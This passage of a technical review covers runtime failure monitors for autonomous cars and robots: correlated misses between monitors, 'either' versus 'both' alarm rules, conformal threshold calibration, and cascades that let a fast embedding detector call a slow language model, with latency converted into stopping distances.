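### When errors coincide

Independence is a convenient assumption, and usually an optimistic one. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of failures that two monitors miss, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

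m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two monitors each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, 1% of failures will get past both. That rises to 3.7% if their misses have a correlation of 0.3.

Engineers met this problem long before neural networks became common in cars. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, a collection of technical notes from 2020, reviews experiments in which different software versions performed the same function. Using different versions could bring significant gains, but they were usually well below what would be expected if the versions failed independently. Studies sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry found the same pattern. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks that interpret images, even when they use different sources of data. Its findings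 do not directly apply to sensors as different as a camera and a radar.

A language-model detector and SCOD work very differently, which should make their errors less alike. But if both depend on the same camera, a wet leaf on the glass can hide a pedestrian from both. Darkness and heavy rain can also make the scene description incomplete while causing errors in the perception model.

Few studies measure how much the failures caught by different monitors overlap. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does so for two monitors, neither of which uses a language model, on simulated robot arms. The detector estimates from the current image whether the robot is failing. The predictor forecasts the result of the robot's next actions and estimates the risk from that forecast. In one set of 150 runs, a robot controlled by the OpenVLA policy failed 75 times.

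| Monitors that raised an alarm | Failed runs (75) | Successful runs (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 |

The predictor missed 17 failures and the detector missed 30. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about seven of the same failures, but they both missed 13, a correlation of about 0.4. With another policy, π₀, both monitors missed nine of 60 failures, compared with about four expected under independence. Some overlap was likely because the predictor reuses the representation that the detector learned. With OpenVLA, pooling still caught 62 failures, compared with 58 for the better monitor alone, but false alarms rose from 13 to 21.

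A monitor can also predict failure well on its own but add nothing when combined with another. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors for two driving models, one that draws lane maps and one that plans end to end. For the lane-map model, a monitor that used only the model's output was stronger than one that used its internal values, and adding the internal values to the output monitor did not improve it by a statistically resolved amount. A test of pooling should therefore compare the pooled monitor with its best member, not only with no monitor.

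### Either alarm, both alarms, or several in a row

Liu and colleagues compared "either" with "both" on four combinations of robot policy and task set. "Either" raised alarms earlier in all four and had better balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) in three.

Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, however rare failures are. In the OpenVLA runs, switching from "both" to "either" caught 21 more failures and raised 15 more false alarms, which is a good trade-off when half of all runs fail. If one run in 1,000 failed, the same change would add about 700 false alarms for each extra failure caught. That might be acceptable if an alarm only slowed the car slightly, but probably not if it stopped the car on a motorway.

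Anomalies are even rarer for a car. Suppose that a car meets one semantic anomaly in 100 hours of driving, and that the monitors make 720,000 checks in that time. With the 2023 figures, "either" would have a 94% chance of catching the anomaly and would raise about 198,000 false alarms. "Both" would have a 28% chance of catching it and would raise about 11,000. For half the alarms from "either" to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 770,000 checks. Many false alarms would be repeats about the same object, so a remote operator could see them grouped into fewer events, but even at ten alarms per event, "either" would still produce about 20,000 false events.

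An alarm from both monitors means more than an alarm from one. Dividing the hit rate by the false-positive rate gives the factor by which an alarm raises the odds of a real anomaly. This factor is about 4.2 for the language model, 4.3 for SCOD and 3.4 for the "either" rule. For the "both" rule it is 18, because the factors multiply when errors are independent. Hits were counted generously, so these ratios are better for comparing the rules than for estimating the odds on a road.

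Requiring both signals to agree also delays warnings. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents FIPER, which measures the novelty of an observation and the uncertainty of the robot's actions, and warns when both are high. It requires both because many unusual observations are harmless and a policy can be briefly uncertain during a successful run. When Liu and colleagues tested FIPER with OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 77% for their own "either" rule. But FIPER's alarms came, on average, almost half a run after the failure began, while the "either" rule's came slightly before it. These times are approximate because a VLM estimated when each failure began.

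Requiring several alarms in a row from one monitor also suppresses false alarms, but the benefit is limited because the cause of a false alarm, such as an ordinary traffic light, usually stays in view. If the language model's false alarms were independent from one check to the next, three in a row would occur with probability 0.22³, or about 0.011, leaving about 77 an hour. If each false alarm instead had an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.22 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14, leaving about 1,000 an hour.

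The rule also misses some real anomalies. Suppose an anomaly is visible for six observations, and a monitor has a 60% chance of flagging it in each one, independently of the others. At least one alarm is almost certain, but the three in a row that the rule requires occur only 48% of the time. At two checks a second, the third alarm comes at least one second after the first, and a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres in that second.

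### A statistical check pooled with a vision-language model

The closest test of pooling a semantic monitor with a non-semantic one comes from robotics. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) monitored robots whose learned policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out part of it and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. A policy that is working well may pass an obstacle on either side, but it should not keep switching sides from one plan to the next.

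Their statistical check, STAC, samples many possible plans at each step and compares their distribution with the previous step's over the period both cover. It adds up the differences as the robot works and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. This catches erratic behaviour but misses a robot that lays a blanket in the wrong place while its plans stay consistent from step to step. Agia and colleagues therefore also show a VLM the video so far, the task description and the elapsed time, and ask whether the robot is failing. An alarm from either monitor counts as a detected failure.

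The table gives the share of failed runs caught, followed by the share of successful runs that raised a false alarm. The last column is calculated from the separate rates, assuming independence.

| Task and main type of failure | STAC | VLM | Either, measured | Either, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic | 99% / 6% | 77% / 9% | 100% / 13% | 100% / 14% |
| Covering an object, lack of progress | 12% / 7% | 85% / 7% | 88% / 11% | 87% / 14% |
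| Closing a box, lack of progress | 65% / 3% | 88% / 11% | 96% / 14% | 96% / 14% |
| Pushing a real chair, mixed | 80% / 10% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 10% | 98% / 10% |

The measured results are close to what we would expect if STAC and the VLM erred independently, so the two did not tend to miss the same failures. This is the best available support for the premise about correlated misses, which the 2023 experiment could not test. But the evidence comes from only four sets of robot-arm runs, and the set with the real chair had just ten failures and ten successes.

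In all three simulated tests, the pooled monitor caught more failures than either monitor did alone, but it was not always more accurate overall. In one box test, where STAC alone was nearly perfect, adding the VLM lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%. In the blanket task, adding STAC to the VLM lowered accuracy from 90% to 88%. Accuracy rose from 89% to 92% in the other box test, where each monitor caught a substantial share of the failures the other missed.

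The choice of VLM mattered at least as much as the pooling. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for the box task and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a vote among three prompts, for the blanket task. Had they swapped the models, GPT-4o would have raised false alarms on 95% of successful blanket runs and Claude on 65% of successful box runs. Under the "either" rule, the pooled monitor raises every false alarm that the VLM raises. The results therefore depend on knowing which model suits the task before the robot starts work.

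Agia and colleagues acknowledge that raising an alarm when either monitor does can add together the monitors' false alarms, but they defend the rule on practical grounds. Weighting the monitors would require examples of failures, which they assumed they did not have. The rule also makes it easy to see which monitor raised an alarm, and it lets a fast check and a slow VLM run at their own speeds. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which they consider tolerable when a robot is merely making no progress.

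Their false-alarm rates are per run, not per check. The box task lasts up to 24 seconds, so false alarms in 13% of runs would mean about 20 per hour of continuous work. That is about a hundredth of the figure for "either" in the 2023 driving test, although the tasks differ too much to compare the methods fairly.

### Conformal calibration

STAC's low false-alarm rate comes partly from conformal calibration, a way of setting a threshold with a guarantee and without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. For a car, it would work as follows. The developer runs the monitor on M uneventful trips, records the highest score from each one and sorts these M numbers. To keep the share of uneventful trips with a false alarm at or below δ, the developer sets the threshold at the k-th smallest number, where

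k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 trips and δ = 0.05, k is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score.

The guarantee holds if a new uneventful trip is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the trips is equally likely. The new trip's highest score is then equally likely to take any of the M + 1 possible ranks, so the probability that it exceeds the k-th smallest recorded score is at most (M + 1 − k)/(M + 1), which is no more than δ. In the example, this bound is 2/51, or about 4%.

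The formula also sets a minimum amount of data. For a 5% limit with ten trips, k would be 11, but there are only ten scores. Setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. Agia and colleagues calibrated their real robot on ten runs at the 95th percentile, so that test cannot have a 5% guarantee. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 trips takes at least 999 recorded trips, which a large fleet could collect easily.

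Using one score per trip matters because the checks within a trip depend on each other, and because an error that is rare in one check becomes likely over many. The 2023 thresholds allowed 5% of individual observations to raise an alarm, or 360 an hour. A 5% limit on half-hour trips would allow about one trip with a false alarm every ten hours. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their detector, using thresholds that varied over a run. With OpenVLA, calibrating each moment separately gave a balanced accuracy of 62%. Calibrating for the run as a whole gave 74%, but the alarms came later.

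Lowering the false-alarm limit raises the threshold, so the monitor catches fewer failures. Conformal calibration chooses a point on that trade-off but does not make the underlying score more informative. It does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. Its guarantee on false alarms is also an average over all the sets of trips the developer might have recorded, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

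Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail on a road. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states it as a condition of its guarantee for robots, then relies on the observation that scores from successful runs looked similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But when Agia and colleagues calibrated three monitors that measure how unusual a scene looks, the monitors raised false alarms on 2% to 5% of successful runs with familiar boxes and on every successful run with boxes of unfamiliar sizes.

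In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the novelty was harmless, such as fruit or a pan in the background. Two out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors with conformal thresholds raised false alarms on 42% and 46% of successful runs, compared with 19% for a measure of the policy's own uncertainty.

The 2023 driving data show a similar effect, although the thresholds there were simple percentiles without a conformal guarantee. The Mahalanobis monitor had a false-positive rate of 5% on the ordinary drives used to set its threshold, but on the other drives it flagged 37% of the observations with no anomaly in view. A monitor calibrated on summer drives could similarly raise more false alarms in autumn fog.

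Pooling complicates the guarantee further. If two monitors have false-alarm limits δ₁ and δ₂, raising an alarm when either monitor does can cause false alarms on up to δ₁ + δ₂ of trips, so a developer who wants 5% overall could give each monitor 2.5%. If both must agree, the false-alarm rate is at most the smaller of the two limits. These calculations require a limit for each monitor. Agia and colleagues prove one for STAC but claim none for the pooled monitor, because they treat the VLM as a black box that answers yes or no. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis that includes the same work, still leaves joint calibration to future research.

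One possible solution is for the VLM to give a numerical score. Both monitors' scores would then be put on a common scale, and the higher of the two would be calibrated over each whole trip. The argument from ranks works for any score, so it would apply to the pooled alarm even if the two monitors' errors were strongly correlated. The recorded trips would still have to resemble the trips on which the car uses the monitor, and any change to the VLM, its prompt or the driving software would require recalibration.

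## A fast detector that calls a slow reasoner

A pooled system runs both monitors continuously, even though the language model's answer may arrive after the car has reached the hazard. A cascade continuously runs only a fast detector that needs little compute, and calls the slow reasoner when that detector raises an alarm. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents such a cascade, called AESOP. Its fast stage compares what the robot observes with its stored experience. If the observation is unfamiliar, a language model assesses whether the novelty is dangerous and selects a fallback. While the model runs, a planner ensures that the fallbacks remain feasible.

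The planner is necessary because of the delays. Sinha and colleagues measured them on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots, which queried the GPT models over the internet. The table converts each delay to the distance a car covers in that time at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s).

| Step | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding with MPNet (110 million parameters) | 0.03 s | 0.4 m |
| Embedding with Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 0.32 s | 4.4 m |
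| Language model, as assumed in simulation | 1.5 s | 21 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning, average | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning, average | 18.9 s | 262 m |

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h. At that speed, it would travel almost that far during the 1.5 seconds assumed in simulation, and more than eleven times as far while GPT-4 reasoned.

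Newer models are more capable but not necessarily quicker. In *DrivingBench* (2026), current models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they worked out the next command. The median time between a model's previous action and its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra, 12.5 seconds for Grok and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. The car was moving slowly and covered a median of about 4 metres between the last image Astra received and the start of its command. At 50 km/h, it would travel 68 metres in 4.9 seconds. Driving is a harder task than judging one scene, but nothing in these figures suggests the delay will disappear as models improve.

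### The fast stage: comparison with stored experience

AESOP starts from N normal observations, recorded when the robot was working safely. For each one, software lists the objects in view and inserts the list into a prompt that also describes the robot and its task. An embedding model turns the prompt into a vector eᵢ. Sinha and colleagues found that this description was necessary because the embedding of an object's name alone did not capture how the object related to the robot.

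On the road, the detector embeds the current observation as e and computes the anomaly score

s(e) = − maxᵢ (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score depends only on the most similar stored observation. Suppose the memory holds the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A new observation at (0.8, 0.6) has similarities of 0.80 and 0.96, so its score is −0.96. Another at (−0.6, 0.8) has similarities of −0.60 and 0.28, so its score is −0.28. The second observation is more anomalous because its score is higher.

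The threshold τ comes from the stored observations themselves:

τ = the smallest q for which |{i : s₋ᵢ(eᵢ) ≤ q}| / N ≥ α.

Here s₋ᵢ(eᵢ) is the score of a stored observation when the detector compares it with all the others. If the detector also compared it with itself, it would match perfectly and always score −1. With 1,000 observations and α = 0.95, τ is the 950th score in ascending order, and the detector raises an alarm for any score above it. About 5% of normal observations like the stored ones will then trigger false alarms. Unlike conformal calibration, this simple quantile does not guarantee a false alarm rate, and Sinha and colleagues leave conformal calibration to later work.

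Most of their results use the five closest matches instead of one. They tested the method on written scenes from three domains. The hardest was an air taxi with 18,400 scenarios, where a "flying bird" was normal but a "swarming flock of birds" was anomalous. Detectors built on MPNet and Mistral classified 93% and 94% of the scenes correctly. GPT-4 was right on 75% when it answered at once and 86% when it reasoned in writing first. The small models had the advantage of a memory that covered nearly every normal concept in the test, whereas GPT-4 had no record of what this aircraft usually met.

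That record partly solves the earlier problem that a language model does not know what a particular vehicle can handle. The variety of the record matters more than its size. Accuracy rose steadily as the record covered more kinds of object, but with diminishing returns as the number of observations grew. A fleet would therefore gain more from a few streets with objects it had not recorded than from another million kilometres of the same motorway.

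### The slow stage: is the novelty dangerous?

A keyboard on the ground is new to a delivery drone but does not affect its landing, while a second drone on the landing pad does affect it. The slow stage has to tell these cases apart. AESOP's prompt contains the scene description and a list of d fallbacks, and the language model returns a number from 0 to d. Zero means the robot may continue, and any other number selects a fallback.

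The following table shows how often models chose a fallback in the air taxi scenes, all of which contained an anomaly.

| Model | Dangerous anomalies | Harmless anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with reasoning | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 89% | 10% |

GPT-4 with reasoning was the most accurate model, but it took 18.9 seconds to answer in the drone tests. The model that answered in about three seconds would have diverted the aircraft for more than a quarter of the harmless novelties. Current models would probably do better, but these results do not show that one model can be both fast enough and accurate enough. The test also measured only whether the model chose a fallback, not whether it chose the right one, which Sinha and colleagues say needs further study.

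A model can also describe a scene well and still decide badly. When Nguyen and colleagues asked a small VLM what was in the scene, it mentioned the relevant people in about 80% of both anomalous and normal frames, but the anomaly did not affect its decisions or forecasts. If the slow stage always picks a fallback, every false alarm causes a needless stop, and if it always answers "continue", the cascade's only effect is an occasional slowdown.

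### Keeping the fallbacks open while the model thinks

AESOP's planner uses model predictive control (MPC). At every time step it computes a plan for the next T steps, carries out only the first action and then plans again. An ordinary MPC planner computes one plan. AESOP computes a normal plan, numbered 0, and a recovery plan for each available fallback i, which must end in a recovery region Rᵢ, such as a landing zone or a parking bay. With x for the robot's state, u for its actions and f for the equation of its motion, the planner minimises the cost of the normal plan subject to these conditions:

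- xⁱ(k+1) = f(xⁱ(k), uⁱ(k)), with every state and action within its permitted limits.
- xⁱ(T+1) lies in Rᵢ for every fallback i.
- uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0), so the normal plan and all the recovery plans begin with the same action.
- uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for all fallbacks i and j during the first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take.

Because the plans share their first action, the robot can always take one normal step and still have a fallback. After an alarm, the robot follows the K steps that the recovery plans share, which does not commit it to any one of them. If the model outputs "continue", the robot returns to normal operation. Otherwise, it follows the recovery plan to the chosen region.

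Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when an alarm sounds 30 metres before a crossing. It can either stop in its lane or pull into a free bay, both before the crossing, and the language model takes 1.5 seconds to respond. If the car keeps its speed, it has 9 metres left when the response arrives, but hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 16 metres. If it instead brakes gently at 3 m/s² as soon as the alarm sounds, it covers 17.5 metres while waiting and slows to 34 km/h. It then has 12.5 metres left and can stop in 7.4 by braking hard, or accelerate again if the scene is harmless.

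With a limit of 4.3 seconds, which Sinha and colleagues used on their real drone, a car braking steadily would have nearly stopped before the answer came, so waiting would itself amount to a fallback. Stopping also limits what the car can do next. In *DrivingBench*, the Corolla's power steering turned the wheel only once the car was rolling, so a steering change took a median of 4.0 seconds from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was already moving.

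### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find a valid set of plans at the start, then:

1. The robot always stays within the permitted limits on its states and actions.
2. At least one fallback is available at every moment.
3. If the language model picks fallback i after an alarm at time t, the robot is in region Rᵢ from time t + T + 1 onwards.

The proof is by induction. If a recovery plan exists now, the robot can carry out the plan's first action and keep the rest. The plan ends in a region where the robot can stay indefinitely, so adding one more step there makes the plan full length again. After an alarm, the planner stops adding steps and counts down both T and K, so the plans that were valid at the alarm remain valid until the slow reasoner's answer arrives.

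The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The answer arrives within K steps. On the real drone, K was the 95th percentile of 500 trial delays, so about one answer in twenty could come late. None did in the flights, but the theorem does not cover a late answer, and AESOP has no rule for one.
- The equation of motion is exact. The drone's model left out the cushion of air near a surface, which pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land.
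- The recovery regions are safe places to remain. A landed drone can stay where it is, but another vehicle may hit a car that has stopped in a traffic lane.

The theorem does not guarantee that the alarm will sound when there is danger, or that the language model will choose well. It also does not guarantee that the car will avoid the hazard, because the planner enforces only the limits its designers wrote. If floodwater begins 10 metres ahead and is not among the planner's obstacles, the shared part of the recovery plans can take the car into the water without violating any condition of the theorem.

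### Recovery in the drone tests

Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. The drone had four landing regions, and the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to answer. A flight succeeded if the drone reached the region the model chose. AESOP succeeded in all 500. A simple planner that looked for a recovery path only after the model answered succeeded in 15%. A third planner, which kept recovery plans ready but flew on normally until the answer came, succeeded in 23%.

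The 100% figure confirms that the software behaves as the theorem guarantees when the assumptions hold, as they did in this simulation. It does not measure whether the model chose correctly. The low scores of the other two planners are more informative, because they show that recovery plans are of little use if the robot flies too far to carry them out while it waits for the model.

In demonstrations on the real drone, AESOP responded correctly to a clear landing pad, an occupied pad, two occupied pads and a harmless keyboard. There were too few demonstrations to estimate an error rate. The planner has never controlled a car, in simulation or on a road, because the driving test covered only the detector.

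### The driving comparison

For that test, Sinha and colleagues reused the billboards with stop signs and the trucks with traffic lights from the 2023 simulation but left out its strange objects, so the scores below are not comparable with those of 2023. CLIP embeds images directly, and GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

| Detector | Input | Anomalies caught | False-positive rate |
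|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings | True list of objects | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings | True list of objects | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V | Image | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-4V with reasoning | Image | 89% | 10% |
| SCOD | Image | 40% | 6% |
| Mahalanobis | Image | 40% | 13% |

Mistral's result looks best, but its object lists came from the simulator's true data because the object detector made the same errors with stop signs as in 2023. With the detector's own output, Mistral's average accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. Sinha and colleagues argue that the corrected lists represent a car with reliable object detection, but reliably detecting odd combinations is much of what a semantic monitor must do. Comparing CLIP with GPT-4V is fairer because both received the same kind of input. CLIP caught nearly as many anomalies as GPT-4V did with reasoning and raised half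 as many false alarms.

MPNet, the fastest embedding model, was also the weakest. It did about as well as Mistral on written scenes with at most three objects, but its accuracy dropped as the number of objects grew, and a busy street contains many. Mistral takes 0.32 seconds per check, which still allows two or three checks a second.

### What the fast stage misses

The slow stage cannot correct a missed alarm, because nobody asks it anything. Let A be the event that the fast stage raises an alarm during a real hazard, and B the event that the slow stage then recognises the danger. The share of hazards that the cascade catches is at most

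P(A) × P(B | A).

The share of hazards the cascade handles safely can be lower than the share it catches, since the slow stage's answer may come too late or name the wrong fallback. Suppose the slow stage recognises 89% of the dangers it receives, whichever fast stage is used, as GPT-4 with reasoning did in the air taxi scenes. The cascade would then catch at most 85% of hazards with Mistral as its fast stage, 77% with CLIP and 61% with MPNet. A better language model in the slow stage could raise these figures, but even a perfect one would catch only 69% with MPNet.

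The cascade's accuracy follows the "both must agree" rule from the comparison of pooling methods, with the same trade-off. If the fast stage flags 5% of normal observations and the slow stage confirms 10% of those, only 0.5% lead to a fallback. At two checks a second, that is 36 fallbacks an hour. The slow stage alone would trigger 720 if it had a 10% false-positive rate and could keep up. Most false alarms in the cascade also cause only a brief slowdown.

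The fast detector will tend to miss familiar hazards. A school bus with flashing lights appears in any large record of city driving, so its embedding will have close matches and the detector won't flag it. Yet Waymo's cars mishandled that scene. If a car once passed a stopped bus illegally and nobody noticed, the developer could even store the recording as normal experience, which would make the next such bus look more normal. A fast stage that measures novelty works much better for unusual scenes, like the truck with traffic lights, than for common scenes that the car misunderstands.

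*ReactVAU* (2026), a system that looks for anomalies in live video, averages the fast module's score with the score from a slow module's second check, giving slightly more weight to the slow one. A strong fast score can therefore still lead to a detection when the slow score is weaker. The slow module still has to run, so averaging does not help with a hazard that never triggers the second check.

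### New scenery and new meaning

For the driving scores above, the memory held normal observations of the same streets where the anomalies later appeared. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the memory, CLIP's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 57%. CLIP's embeddings mix what a scene looks like with what it means, so the detector flagged ordinary streets with unfamiliar buildings as anomalous.

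Sinha and colleagues write that text embeddings avoid this problem because an object list leaves out visual appearance. Their figures support only a weaker claim. Even with true object lists, Mistral's false-positive rate rose from 5% on familiar routes to 19% on unfamiliar ones, though that is still far lower than CLIP's.

False alarms are cheap in a cascade, but they are not free, because the car slows down for each one. If the detector makes a check every Δ seconds, raises false alarms at rate f and waits K seconds for each answer, the share of ordinary driving spent waiting is

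K / (K + Δ/f).

The table uses Δ = 0.5 and K = 1.5 seconds and assumes independent false alarms.

| Detector and route | Anomalies caught | False-positive rate | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, familiar | 86% | 5% | 13% |
| CLIP, new | 99% | 57% | 63% |
| Mistral, familiar | 95% | 5% | 13% |
| Mistral, new | 96% | 19% | 36% |

The true shares would be lower, because false alarms cluster and the car could skip repeated calls about the same object. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the detector should learn from the slow stage's answers and not call it twice about the same harmless novelty. But a delay longer than 1.5 seconds would raise the shares. If a robotaxi service opened in a new district with a CLIP detector, its cars could hesitate almost constantly until they had recorded the area.

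### Could a non-semantic monitor raise the first alarm?

AESOP's planner works with any detector that is fast enough, so SCOD or the Mahalanobis monitor could replace the embeddings. Each caught 40% of the semantic anomalies in the driving comparison, so a cascade that relied on either would miss 60% even with a perfect language model behind it. With a slow stage that recognises 89%, it would catch at most 36%, compared with 77% for CLIP.

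A lower threshold would catch more anomalies but also raise more false alarms, which a cascade tolerates better than a pooled monitor does. At the loose threshold from the 2023 experiment, SCOD flagged 46% of the correct outputs. At that rate, by the formula above, the car would spend 58% of its time waiting for answers, most of them about false alarms. Neither monitor is therefore an adequate first stage on its own for semantic anomalies.

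They could still serve as a second trigger alongside the embeddings, since SCOD detects perception errors that an embedding of the object list may not reveal. But an alarm about perception should lead directly to a fallback, or the slow stage should receive the raw image. If the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the object list sent to the language model will not include her, and the model may return "continue" and cancel a correct alarm.

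AESOP's predecessor, described in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), worked in that direct way. It is designed to bring a robot to safety when the robot can no longer trust its camera. The planner allows for a chosen amount of perception error in normal conditions. It also keeps a fallback plan that uses only measurements that remain reliable, such as speed, and ends in a recovery set, where the robot is safe without the camera. As soon as the monitor raises an alarm, the robot carries out the last valid fallback plan, with no language model involved. The 23% in the drone test was for a version of this planner that had to wait for a language model's answer, not for the original design.

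The threshold also works differently from AESOP's. The developer collects runs in which perception failed, notes the anomaly score at the first moment of each failure, and has the monitor stay silent only when the current score is lower than nearly all of these. With n recorded failures and a chosen risk δ, the probability that the robot stays within its safety limits for a whole run is at least

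1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − D.

D is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much failures in use differ from the recorded ones. If they have the same distribution, D is 0, and 49 failures with δ = 0.03 give a 95% guarantee. This method limits missed failures, whereas conformal calibration on uneventful trips, described earlier, limits false alarms. However, it needs examples of failure, at least 20 for a useful monitor with a 5% limit and at least 1,000 for one with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

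The test used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, then tested in rain, snow and darkness. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After calibration on 100 runs, the share of failures missed in 900 new runs stayed within the guaranteed limit at every setting, with almost no false alarms for limits as low as 5%. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

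A non-semantic monitor can be an excellent trigger when it detects the failure that matters. Bad weather degraded both the image and the position estimate, and stopping on an empty runway was safe. AESOP added a choice between fallbacks and a way back to normal operation, but it dropped its predecessor's guarantee on missed alarms and allowance for disturbances and sensor error.

### Reasoning before the alarm

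Another way to deal with a slow model is to query it in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does this. FORTRESS also addresses a gap in AESOP's theorem, which does not cover hazards unknown to the planner.

While the robot works normally, a VLM looks for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs" and marks them in the image as possible goals. A language model lists ways in which things could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS embeds each of these failure modes as a vector e_φ. For a description of what lies near a point x, embedded as e(x), it computes the distance

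d(x) = 1 − (e(x) · e_φ) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e_φ‖)

and treats the point as unsafe if d(x) is below a threshold. The threshold comes from descriptions of safe scenes, most of which must lie farther from the failure mode. In this way FORTRESS could tell a ladder, which was safe to approach, from a person on a ladder, which was not. When a separate runtime monitor raises an alarm, the planner searches for a path to one of the stored goals that avoids both obstacles and unsafe points.

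On a real drone, finding the goals took 5.8 seconds and listing the failure modes took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, only the safety check and the path search remained, which took 0.011 seconds and an average of 1.28 seconds. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 18 metres in that time, so it would still help to have a path ready before the alarm, as AESOP does. Preparing early is also harder for a car, because at that speed it travels 81 metres while the VLM looks for goals, and a parking bay in the image may be behind it by then.

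In simulation, FORTRESS found and carried out a safe landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. A planner that Ganai and colleagues adapted from AESOP for comparison flew into places such as a rooftop party or the area around a fire engine, because it avoided physical obstacles but did not account for their meaning.

The safety check reached a balanced accuracy of 90% on written scenes for an autonomous vehicle with the best embedding model, compared with 86% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that took 2.7 seconds per question. But that embedding model reached only 66% on data from a real walking robot, where a different one came first with 90%. Ganai and colleagues also acknowledge that their fallback goals are stationary and their unsafe zones have a fixed radius, whereas a car may need to merge into moving traffic. And since FORTRESS waits for another monitor's alarm, it depends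 on that monitor just as the cascade depends on its first stage.

### Reasoning inside the planner

Work from 2026 has moved towards combining the fast and slow paths in one driving model. In *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026), a router decides for each scene whether the model should reason at length before it plans. On 574 driving samples, planning accuracy was about 74% when the model never reasoned, 78% when it always did and 80% when the router chose. On average, selective reasoning took 7% longer than no reasoning and 17% less time than constant reasoning.

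Constant reasoning did worse than selective reasoning, which favours cascades even apart from their speed. The study suggests that full reasoning may identify nonexistent risks in simple scenes, but it gives only one example, in which this led to a needlessly cautious manoeuvre. The average delay doesn't show how long the car waits in the difficult scenes where the router calls for reasoning, which is the figure that matters most for safety.

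*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes systems with other triggers, such as uncertainty in the model or a conflict between its candidate plans. Some systems have no trigger. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a model that always produces a valid path in one pass and adds written reasoning only if there is time, which allows it to plan ten times a second. Interrupting the reasoning lowers the plan's quality somewhat but never leaves the car without a plan. *TacitVLA* (2026) presents a model that generates no reasoning text while driving. Each call takes 127 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.8 metres.

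These designs shorten the delay, but they are planners, not monitors. A router inside the driving model has the same weakness as AESOP's fast stage: it will not trigger reasoning about a scene it misclassifies as simple. It may also misread the scene in the same way as the planner, because both belong to the same system. The survey notes that when a model reasons only in its internal values, without producing text, it is difficult to tell whether an unsafe decision came from perception, the forecast or the training objective. A separate VLM that runs continuously, as *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes, would not depend on a first alarm, but it would have to be fast enough to assess every scene.

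## A semantic observer beside the driving system: what it may command and on what evidence

A cascade sends its slow model only the scenes that its fast detector scores as unfamiliar. Alternatively, a vision-language model (VLM) can check every scene. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, a feasibility study from March 2026, calls such a model a semantic observer. It runs once or twice a second beside the driving system and outside the control loop, so the car keeps steering and braking while the model works. A high-confidence anomaly triggers a separate fail-safe system that takes over the driving, but the model can still detect the anomaly too late.

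### A 7-billion-parameter model, twice a second

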